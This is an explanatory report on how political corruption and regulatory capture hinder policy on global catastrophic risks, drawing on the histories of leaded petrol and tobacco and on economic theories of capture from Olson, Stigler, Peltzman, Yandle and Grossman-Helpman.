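# Political corruption as an obstacle to policy on global catastrophic risk

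## What corruption and capture mean, and why they matter for catastrophic risk

Political corruption is the use of public office for private gain. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm human well-being worldwide, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, extreme climate change or a disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Corruption becomes relevant to catastrophic risk when a policy that would make such an event less likely would also cost somebody a lot of money. For example, a law that closes coal plants gives a small benefit to each of billions of people, most of whom will never notice it, while the costs fall on a few dozen companies, which notice immediately. Political scientists call this concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. It gives the companies a far stronger reason than the public has to try to influence the officials who decide.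 They can do so through bribery, or legally through campaign donations, job offers, commissioned research and paid advocates.

The first question is whether the world is poorly prepared for catastrophe, which is not fully settled. It is even less clear how much of any poor preparation comes from this kind of influence.

### Do governments spend too little?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that preventing catastrophes is worth funding under the cost-benefit method that US agencies already apply to road safety and air pollution. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their proposed measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, steps to lower the danger of nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They estimate that ten years of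 these measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion.

To estimate the benefit, Shulman and Thornley suppose that the whole package lowers the chance of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. In a world of fewer than nine billion people, an event that kills five billion gives each American at least five chances in nine of dying. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million people. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a statistical life (what people will pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average) is $7 million, so the total benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this at 7% a year for ten years, as if all the money were spent on the first day and all the benefit arrived on the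 last, which leaves $646 billion.

The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. It draws on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of disaster over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that nobody knows how to check the accuracy of such numbers. That seems right, but the argument has some margin for error, since on the same cautious assumptions the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley also make a second argument that doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion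 a year, which is more than their pandemic measures would cost, so even a treasury official who dismisses the risk of AI disaster should want to fund those measures.

Some of these policies pay for themselves by the government's own method of accounting, yet the government does not adopt them.

### Kemp's thesis

One possible answer is that the people who produce the risk also stop governments from dealing with it. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse and a co-author of *Democratising Risk*, makes a strong version of this argument. The website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all share one source, "secretive, unchecked, power". In his chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, he writes that a small number of powerful producers, whom he calls the "Agents of Doom", are responsible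 for every human-made catastrophic hazard and "have played a starring role in thwarting societal responses".

Kemp's argument contains two claims that need separate support. The first, that a few actors produce most of the hazard, is fairly easy to accept. Individuals can't build nuclear arsenals, and Kemp notes that ten countries account for over three quarters of cumulative carbon emissions. The second, that the same actors blocked the response, is a claim about politics. His evidence for it in the chapter comes almost entirely from the fossil-fuel industry, and he extends it to all the other hazards in a single sentence.

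The thesis also covers much more than corruption. Some of Kemp's producers of risk are states. A weapons laboratory can be secretive and unchecked without anyone in it profiting personally, and so can an agency with a dual mandate, meaning a legal duty both to promote an industry and to police it. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) traces the competition between companies and between countries back to human psychology. Cremer and Kemp's criticism of their own field is harder to dismiss. They complain that scholars of existential risk rarely examine what drives the production of risk, and tend to treat dangerous technologies as things that simply arrive. That is a good reason to study the producers, but it doesn't tell us what we would find.

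### Bribes, donations and dependence

In the narrow sense, political corruption covers only illegal acts. The standard example is bribery, which means giving an official something of value in exchange for an official act. The broader sense also includes legal dependence on private money, and two American theorists have shaped this usage.

Dennis Thompson, in *Ethics in Congress* (1995), described institutional corruption, in which an official's gain is political, usually campaign money, rather than personal. The official serves the donor in a way that proper procedure would rule out, and the exchange tends to damage the institution. Everyone involved may be decent and law-abiding. Lawrence Lessig's *Republic, Lost* (2011) narrowed this to what he called dependence corruption. The framers of the US constitution meant Congress to depend on the people, but members who must spend much of their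 time raising money also come to depend on donors, who want different things than the people do.

Economists working with the World Bank popularised the term "state capture" around 2000 to describe firms in post-communist countries paying officials to write laws in their favour, which goes much further than paying a clerk to overlook a law. Lobbying is any attempt to persuade officials or legislators by argument, information or pressure. It is legal in most countries and not in itself corrupt. The revolving door is the movement of people between government jobs and jobs in the industry that government oversees.

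An invented case may help distinguish these. A senator chairs the committee that must approve a bill requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to check every order against a list of dangerous sequences. One company expects the checks to cost it $20 million a year.

Suppose the company's chief executive sends the senator $100,000 and she agrees, in return, to keep the bill off the agenda. That is a bribe, and both of them could go to prison. Suppose instead that the company's managers each give her campaign the legal maximum and ask for nothing, and she lets the bill lie because she will need their money again in two years. This breaks no law, but on Lessig's account it is still corruption. Finally, suppose the company's chief biologist shows her that the list flags thousands of harmless orders while missing several of the worst pathogens, and she sends the bill back for redrafting because he has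 convinced her. That is honest persuasion, and a legislature that shut it out would write worse laws. From outside, the three cases look much the same, because in each one the company approached the senator and the bill stalled. In practice, the same company may well make donations and offer honest advice in the same week.

Regulatory capture is a different kind of concept because it depends on the policy's outcome. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad policy that industry did not influence is therefore not capture, and neither is a good policy that a company persuaded a regulator to adopt. Older usage, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, referred to established firms seeking strict rules to keep competitors out.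 The 2024 definition also covers firms that weaken or prevent rules, which is the usual worry with catastrophic risk.

Wei and colleagues sort the channels of influence by how directly they reach officials. Companies can take part in the policy process themselves, change officials' incentives through donations or the prospect of a job, or control the information that officials see. They can also benefit from cultural capture, where regulators share the industry's background and assumptions and so need little persuading. Less directly, companies can influence academics, think tanks and journalists, who then influence policy. Wei and colleagues leave out bribes because they consider them less relevant to the United States.

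Corruption and capture can therefore occur separately. An official who takes money to approve a reactor that deserved approval is corrupt, but no capture has occurred. A regulator who approves a design that should have failed, out of sincere admiration for its engineers, may be captured without being corrupt in any legal sense.

### Other reasons for inaction

Corruption has serious competitors as an explanation, and several of them would keep governments idle in a world without a single lobbyist.

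Voters are one reason governments neglect prevention. They don't see the catastrophes a government prevents, so they give little credit to whoever paid for the prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in a 2009 study of US elections that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, add two other causes, short election cycles and a general bias towards the present. Their home example is New Zealand, whose pandemic plans before Covid-19 focused narrowly on influenza even though SARS had already shown what a coronavirus could do. People prepared for the disease they knew, and it is hard to think of an industry that stood to gain from that gap.

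States also free ride on each other, because protection from a global catastrophe reaches every country whether or not it has paid. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, given the $646 billion benefit above, but well worth it for a group of countries that split the bill. If the group never forms, nobody funds the measure, even though every finance ministry has acted sensibly by its own standards.

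Scientific uncertainty also holds governments back. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, wrote a book in 2004 on the neglect of catastrophic risk. His reasons for this neglect, as summarised in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021), include the psychology of facing low-probability, high-impact dangers and the decentralised state of world politics. People tend to judge probability by counting past cases, but the worst events have no precedents.

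Finally, people who agree about the danger can disagree in good faith about the remedy. Shulman and Thornley concede that experts differ over the likely effects of the nuclear measures they list. Slowing a technology may also mean going without the cures it would have brought. A minister who rejects a moratorium because she believes it would cause more deaths than it prevented may be badly wrong, but she is not corrupt.

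Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who work on the governance of AI or biotechnology, including civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. One respondent compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. The obstacles the interviewees described were short-term incentives, the lack of a shared policy language, topics that fall outside everyone's remit, and economic and strategic competition. None of these obstacles is capture, which I think is weak evidence against Kemp.

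 The sample is small, Nathan and Hyams built it outward from trusted contacts, and officials seldom volunteer that an industry has captured them.

These explanations are compatible with capture and can contribute to it. A company that wants to block a rule can exploit the short-sightedness of voters and scientific doubt that already exist. Boyd and Wilson mention, in discussing national risk registers, that people may interpret uncertainty in line with their vested interests. Where that happens, scientific uncertainty and industry influence can both have shaped the same decision, and researchers need to find out how much each contributed.

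### What it takes to prove capture

After a disaster, someone nearly always blames capture. The charge is easy to make because its visible signs, a bad outcome and an industry with lobbyists, are present in almost every field of policy. Wei and colleagues observe that companies themselves allege capture when it suits their interests, and they warn against declaring a policy captured while it is still being debated.

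Scholarly research on capture has not always rested on strong evidence either. Posner remarked in 1974 that empirical research on the subject "has not been systematic", and in 2006 the economist Ernesto Dal Bó still found the evidence scarce. The conclusion of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of essays edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, cites both. In his own chapter of the book, Carpenter calls the field's standards of evidence "rather low".

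Carpenter and Moss (2013), in their introduction to the collection, set a stricter standard. They define capture as regulation being consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself", so one bought vote is not enough. Anyone who alleges capture has to state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could overturn. They must also show that the industry intended and acted to shift the policy, and that the policy did shift away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted.

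The public interest is hard to define for catastrophic risk. One can judge an existing agency by whether it does what its statute requires, but with catastrophic risk the complaint is often that the legislature never passed a statute. Cost-benefit analysis of the kind Shulman and Thornley offer can provide a standard instead, though its results depend heavily on the estimate of the risk.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it strong when the regulation does net harm to the public, and weak when the regulation still does some good but less than it could. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. This is only mildly comforting for catastrophic risk, because weak capture can still cause large losses. If an industry trimmed a safety programme so that it reduced risk by 0.1 points less over a decade, the programme might still be worth having, but the trimming would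 have cost Americans something like $646 billion on the figures above.

Adapted to policies that governments delayed or never adopted, the standard comes down to four questions:

1. Was a risk-reducing policy available?
2. Did a private interest act against it?
3. Did officials decide differently as a result?
4. Would other causes have blocked it anyway?

Carpenter and Moss require a stated public interest, which is the source of the question about availability. They also require intent and action, which is the source of the question about private interests. Most accusations skip the causal question of whether those interests changed officials' decisions. An industry can spend heavily against a rule that was never going to pass, or spend heavily and still lose. The question about other causes covers the voters, free riders, uncertainty and honest disagreement discussed earlier. It is usually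 the hardest to answer, because it requires judging what would have happened without the industry's influence. The best evidence tends to come from comparison, either with a country where the industry was weaker or with a time when the industry's position changed and the other causes did not. The rest of this report applies these four questions to each case, beginning with the American companies that put lead into petrol in the 1920s.

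## Leaded petrol and tobacco: companies that paid for the evidence, 1921–1986

Early car engines "knocked" when the fuel ignited at the wrong moment, which limited their power. On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped the knock. Other additives worked too, some better, but enough lead to treat a gallon cost only a penny. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated in 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year, according to *ETHYL*, a history of the product (Kovarik, 2005).

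Leaded petrol poisoned people in nearly every country, though it never threatened to end civilisation. Archives and lawsuits have made public an unusual number of the manufacturers' private letters.

Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The official whose division would have run experiments on the danger objected that they might take a year, and suggested relying on industry for the data. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had looked into the danger, Midgley replied that the question had received serious consideration but nobody had collected experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

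GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust fumes on animals. *A 'Gift of God'?*, by the historians Rosner and Markowitz, traces the contract's revisions. In September 1923 the Bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to the company for "comment and criticism". That August the newly founded Ethyl Corporation, a joint venture of GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, asked to add "approval". The Bureau agreed, which gave Ethyl a veto over the government's research on its product.

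### The deaths at Bayway and the conference of 1925

In late October 1924, five of the 49 men who processed tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 more suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and several other cities and states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal experiments had found no danger to the public. Alice Hamilton, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, noted that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

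Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health was known as an independent expert and advised a labour group that opposed leaded petrol. He was also a consultant to Ethyl. Hayhurst secretly passed the group's criticisms of the Bureau's report to federal officials and wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* defending the fuel's safety. Of the people involved, he probably came closest to using public office for private gain.

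On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought the two sides together in Washington. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. The companies insisted that nothing else could do the job, though they knew this was false. Kovarik found that benzene blends were already on sale, and that Midgley had described alcohol in a 1922 memo as "of course, the fuel of the future". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed.

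Most of the public health experts disagreed with Henderson. They thought it unfair to ban a useful product without firm evidence that it hurt people. Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of university scientists to look for that evidence.

The committee examined 252 men. Some were drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, some did the same jobs with unleaded petrol, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. After seven months, the committee found "no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, as long as its sale was suitably regulated. Its estimate of how much lead would reach the streets depended on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory, which suggested that 70% of the lead stayed inside the engine. That could only have been true of a fairly new engine, because lead can't keep building up inside an engine indefinitely.

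The committee members knew their study was too short to settle the matter. They warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research under public control. Nobody acted on this advice, and Ethyl continued the research instead.

### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. In 1928 he argued that industry rather than the taxpayer should pay for further studies, because the committee had found no immediate danger. Over the next four decades he developed a theory that lead in the body was natural, that the body could cope with it, that it did no harm below a threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood.

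*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) traces the industry's self-regulation to Kehoe's 1925 principle that regulators should act only on hard facts about harm, not on conjecture. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to restrict lead, while the companies controlled most of the means of proving harm. Slow poisoning takes long and expensive studies to detect. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009), the industry was the main funder of research on lead and could stop scientists from publishing without its permission. As a result, nearly all the relevant studies published before the early 1970s favoured the industry.

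Researchers outside this circle came under pressure. In 1943, Randolph Byers reported behavioural problems in 20 children who had survived lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered to fund his research, and when he refused, they threatened to sue him.

Henderson had proposed the opposite rule in 1925, that nobody should introduce a substance like tetraethyl lead until someone had proved it harmless. But nobody can prove a substance completely harmless, so a strict regulator could use this rule to block almost anything. A regulator could have chosen a policy between the two rules, such as allowing sales on condition that independent scientists kept testing the drivers and garage workers, which is close to what the 1926 committee recommended.

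### Patterson's challenge and the phase-down

The challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). While trying to work out the age of the earth from the lead in meteorites, Patterson kept finding his samples contaminated with lead from the air, the water and even his own hair. Once he had learned to keep it out, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. The "normal" amounts of lead in the body, on which Kehoe's theory depended, were typical only of people living in a polluted world.

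In a September 1965 paper, Patterson wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". According to Caltech, he estimated that people carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. Kehoe had reviewed the paper and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified at Senate hearings the following year. Patterson lost his research funding, and members of Caltech's board of visitors who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him. He kept his job and found other funders, and his later measurements of polar ice and ocean sediments confirmed his findings.

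The government moved against lead partly to protect health and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers planned to use these converters to make the deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required, so new cars would need unleaded petrol in any case. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted to cut the lead burned in older cars, to protect children. Partly because nobody else was available, it gave much of this work to Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who were in their first years of employment.

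Bridbord and Hanson later described the opposition they met. A lobbyist for a manufacturer of lead additives offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary. Industry representatives told the EPA's administrator that lead was an essential nutrient. The National Academy of Sciences assessed airborne lead for the agency, but several contributors had industry ties and the EPA chose not to rely on the assessment. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and the departments of commerce and transportation also fought the rule. The EPA issued the rule in December 1973, after an environmental group obtained a court order forcing a decision.

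Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges struck the regulation down. In March 1976 the full appeals court reinstated it and ended Kehoe's rule, at least in law, by holding that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm.

In 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the phase-down, and all sides expected it to weaken the limits on lead. Loeb reports in *Leading the Charge* that the EPA instead tightened them in 1982, and that many refiners who had long opposed regulation now opposed the White House.

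A cost-benefit study helped to justify the last big cut. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) compared the existing limit of 1.10 grams per leaded gallon with a limit of 0.10 grams. It estimated that the stricter limit would cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and bring benefits of $7.8 billion. Most of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, but the EPA declined to rely on that evidence because it was so new. Without the blood-pressure effects, the benefits were still about $1.9 billion, more than three times the cost. The largest remaining benefit was $914 million saved on car maintenance, because lead corrodes exhausts and spark plugs. Benefits to children's health came to $600 million, counting only medical care and remedial teaching. The EPA (1985) announced the new limit that March, and it took effect on 1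 January 1986.

By then several generations had grown up breathing the exhaust. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites a 2022 estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of the living US population by about 824 million points in total. That is roughly two and a half points per person. The estimate covers all the harm from the fuel, only some of which can be blamed on the companies' influence over research.

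### The tobacco companies' committee

The lead companies seem to have developed their method piecemeal, by paying for research that the government did not want to fund, whereas the tobacco companies adopted a similar method deliberately. In December 1953, after experiments had shown that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of the large US tobacco firms met with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and agreed to counter the science with research of their own. The next year they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a respected geneticist, C. C. Little. As his deputy, the committee hired the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

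The committee's official purpose was to study smoking and health, but it looked for research that cast doubt on the link with cancer, paid for more, and publicised the results. In 1954 it sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) reports that the companies' own scientists had already found that smoking was dangerous. Fossil-fuel companies later used doubt about climate change in a similar way.

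### How to mislead people with true results

Weatherall and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that this kind of campaign can work without fraud or bad experiments.

In the model, scientists compare two options. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%. They run trials, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Policymakers run no trials. They start out sceptical of the better option and learn from some of the scientists. A "propagandist" sees all the scientists' results and forwards to the policymakers only those that suggest the better option is worse.

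The same mathematics works for a hazard. Suppose half of all people develop a cough without exposure to a certain chemical, and exposure raises this to 55%. An official thinks there is a 25% chance that the chemical is harmful in this way and a 75% chance that it lowers the rate to 45%. Each exposed person with a cough multiplies the official's odds that the chemical is harmful by 55/45, and each exposed person without one divides them by the same amount. If a study finds coughs in six people out of ten, the official's estimate rises to 33%. If it finds four out of ten, the estimate falls to 18%. Honest research will produce many results of both kinds by chance.

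The number of misleading studies depends on their size. The table shows the chance that a study finds fewer than half its subjects affected when the true rate is 55%, and how many such studies a company could expect if it could afford to test 1,000 people in total.

| Subjects per study | Chance of a misleading result | Studies the money buys | Misleading studies expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.2% | 100 | 26 |
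| 100 | 13.5% | 10 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 1 | almost none |

A company that wants to hide the hazard should therefore fund a hundred small studies and publish only the 26 or so that suit it. Those studies would report coughs in about 91 people out of 260, or 35%, so the chemical would appear to prevent coughing. All hundred studies would show coughs in about 550 people out of 1,000, or 55%. Every published number would be true, so a fact-checker who examined the 26 papers one by one would find nothing wrong.

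In many of Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists directly, or when the difference between the options was large. Adding more scientists did not reliably help. If the policymakers still consulted the same number, the extra research mostly gave the propagandist more stray results to pass on. This is a reason for public funders to pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones. Requiring researchers to publish everything they find also helps.

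The model may make the propagandist's job easier than it is in reality, because its policymakers take each result at face value and never ask why one source keeps sending them favourable ones. An official who knew that a company had picked the studies would discount them, so it mattered that Hayhurst kept his work for Ethyl quiet and that the tobacco companies' committee looked like a research body. The model also can't show how much the tobacco campaign delayed regulation. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that smoking was part of the culture, even among doctors and legislators, and that the industry made large political contributions, so policy might have changed slowly even without the campaign.

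Lead fits the model slightly differently. For decades hardly anybody except Ethyl was doing the research, so the company didn't need to outnumber unwelcome studies with many small ones. This corresponds to the model's worst case, where policymakers hear from almost no independent scientists.

### Did the companies cause the delay?

Two of the four questions are easy to answer for lead. A risk-reducing policy was available in 1925, since several cities and states had already banned leaded petrol and other anti-knock blends were on sale. The companies worked against such a policy, and their own letters show how. It is harder to say whether officials would have allowed leaded petrol without the companies' efforts.

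The companies have a reasonable defence of the 1926 decision. The science was uncertain. Doctors could not explain why some men with lead in their bodies showed no symptoms, and most experts at the conference wanted proof before a ban. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence that low exposure reduces children's IQ to 1979. Leaded petrol also made engines more powerful and efficient when many people feared that oil would run out. Even in 1985, Schwartz and colleagues found that every other way of further raising octane (the fuel's resistance to knock) cost more than lead. The committee would quite possibly have let sales resume even if Ethyl had behaved impeccably, though it would have had a better estimate of the lead in the streets.

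This defence gets weaker with every decade after 1926. The committee had said what was uncertain and who should investigate it. Ethyl took over the investigation, and its medical director spent forty years citing the lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing. Much of the uncertainty regulators faced in 1965 existed because the industry had controlled the research.

Even so, the industry was only partly to blame for the delay. Before 1970 no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards, and Congress could have paid for independent research at any time. In the early 1970s some health officials opposed the EPA's rule in good faith, because they feared it would draw attention away from lead paint, which was poisoning children more severely. The catalytic converter also strongly influenced the timing of the phase-down. GM, which had put lead into petrol,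 sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and by the mid-1970s was building cars that could not run on leaded petrol.

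## How economists explained capture, 1965–1994

Companies sold leaded petrol almost without restriction for half a century, although far more people breathed its exhaust than made money from it. Between 1965 and 1994 economists developed a theory of why small groups win such contests. A hypothetical safety rule illustrates most of the theory. The rule would cost ten firms $2 billion in total and bring benefits worth $10 billion, spread evenly over 100 million people.

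### Why the public stays at home

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member has a larger share of what is at stake. Each of the ten firms stands to lose $200 million, while each member of the public stands to gain $100.

Suppose one firm spends $5 million on a campaign that lowers the chance of the rule passing by ten percentage points. The firm saves $20 million in expectation, so the campaign pays for itself even if the other nine firms contribute nothing. Now suppose a citizen gives $20 to the other side and, on a generous estimate, raises the chance of passage by one in a million. Her expected gain is a hundredth of a cent. If other people's donations get the rule passed, she receives her $100 anyway, so she does better by keeping her money. The same free riding stops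 states from paying for protection against global catastrophes.

Firms are also tempted to free ride, but Posner (1974) pointed out in *Theories of Economic Regulation* that when one member of a small group drops out, the others are likely to follow, and each member knows this. Some large groups do organise. Olson argued that this is because bodies such as trade unions and farmers' associations sell their members useful services, and lobbying is a by-product.

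Posner wasn't convinced that large groups are always at a disadvantage. If an industry with ten members needs $10,000, it has to get $1,000 from each, but an industry with 10,000 members needs only a dollar from each. Similarly, 50 cents from each of the 100 million people who would benefit from the safety rule would match $5 million from each of the ten firms. But somebody has to collect that money, and most of those people have never heard of the rule. With catastrophic risk, many of the people who would benefit have not been born yet and can't contribute.

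### Regulation as a purchase

Olson could explain who would lobby, but not what they would ask for or why a government would agree. Posner reported that some fifteen years of research had found no pattern of regulation correcting market failures such as monopoly and pollution, which many economists had assumed was its purpose. Governments fixed prices and kept out newcomers in trucking, airlines and taxis, where competition would have worked well.

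Some political scientists instead theorized that agencies start out honest and the industries they oversee gradually take them over. Posner asked why an industry strong enough to take over an agency could not stop the legislature from creating it.

George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated regulation as something that governments sell. An industry may want a cash subsidy, a barrier against new competitors, the suppression of substitutes (such as margarine, for butter producers) or fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive, because it draws in new firms that want a share. American oil refiners preferred import quotas to a subsidy, because any firm that opened a refinery could have claimed part of the subsidy.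 The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year or more.

Voters would reject such a scheme if they could vote on it separately. But elections are infrequent and cover every issue at once, so a voter has little reason to study oil quotas. Stigler added that nobody can hold office with the support of "the sum of those who are opposed" to each favour, because these people have little else in common. The beneficiaries of each favour, however, will work hard to replace a legislator who refuses it. Political parties need votes and resources, and the industry provides both. Payment can take respectable forms. Stigler suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because any company can pay a congressman who is a lawyer by hiring his firm, whereas it would have to bribe one who is a doctor.

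Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that every state imposed on trucks around 1930. Trucks were then taking freight from the railways, mostly on short journeys. If the limits reflected the interests of the people affected, they should have been strictest where railway journeys were short, and looser where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. Data from 48 states fitted all three predictions, and the three factors together accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served a single railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000. Stigler admitted that a second test, on when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, gave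 much weaker results.

The article became the standard reference on capture, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler deals mainly with industries that want rules. The ten firms in the invented case want to avoid a rule, but his reasoning still applies to them, since a legislature can sell inaction as easily as a quota.

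### Politicians in the middle

Industries do not always get everything they want, as they would if they could simply buy it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988) recounts how the rise of consumer groups and the experience of the 1970s led Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, to broaden the theory. In Peltzman's 1976 model, a politician who wants to stay in office gains support from an industry by raising its profits but loses support from voters by raising the prices they pay. He raises the price until a further increase would lose him as much support among voters as it gained him from the industry. This price is normally between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

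The same reasoning applies to the safety rule if the politician can choose how strict to make it. Suppose the benefits rise in proportion to strictness, while the costs rise faster because firms make the cheapest improvements first. Suppose also that a dollar of cost to the firms affects the politician's support as much as five dollars of benefit to the public.

| Strength of the rule | Cost to firms ($bn) | Benefit to public ($bn) | Political score (benefit minus five times cost) |
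|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.125 | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| Half | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Three quarters | 1.125 | 7.5 | 1.875 |
| Full | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The politician chooses the half-strength rule, which brings society a net gain of $4.5 billion instead of the $8 billion the full rule would have brought. Moss and Carpenter would call this weak capture. It is easy to miss because a law exists, the industry complains about it and the public is safer than before.

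Peltzman still saw the politician as standing between opposing sides. Bruce Yandle noticed that the sides are sometimes allies. In the late 1970s he reviewed proposed federal regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability. He expected to have to teach the regulators economics, but many already knew it. He was more surprised that some companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

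Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this by comparing such rules to the laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, while the bootleggers have a financial stake in the result. Regulators also like a uniform ban because it is easy to enforce and leaves little room for mistakes.

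The removal of lead from petrol fits this pattern fairly well. Doctors and environmental groups were the Baptists, and the carmakers, who needed unleaded petrol, were the bootleggers. DuPont later became a commercial backer of the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Yandle worried mainly about the waste such alliances produce, but they can also get a rule passed when its benefits are spread too thinly to attract a lobby of their own.

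Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later view that even useful safety rules can favour big firms, which may reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and many smaller banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010. An industry's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence of whether the rule is good. Yandle called his own theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

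### The price of blocking a rule

None of these theories said how much influence would cost. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman supplied a way to calculate it in a model of import tariffs. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, which appeared in a journal in 1994, assumed that politicians care about two things, the contributions they collect and the welfare of voters. Each lobby tells the government how much it will contribute for each possible policy, and the government then chooses the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible:

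G = C + aW

C is total contributions, W is the general welfare (which includes the firms' profits), and a is the weight that politicians give to welfare. If a is zero, they care only about contributions. If a is 2, they will give up two dollars of contributions to make the country one dollar better off.

The safety rule brings benefits of $10 billion and costs of $2 billion, so it raises W by $8 billion. The government values that gain at $8a billion, so the firms must pay it that much to block the rule. They will pay up to $2 billion, which is what the rule would cost them, so they will block it if 8a is less than 2, or a is below 0.25. If a is 0.1, they need to pay only $800 million and will do so, but if a is 1, they would need to pay $8 billion and are better off obeying the rule.

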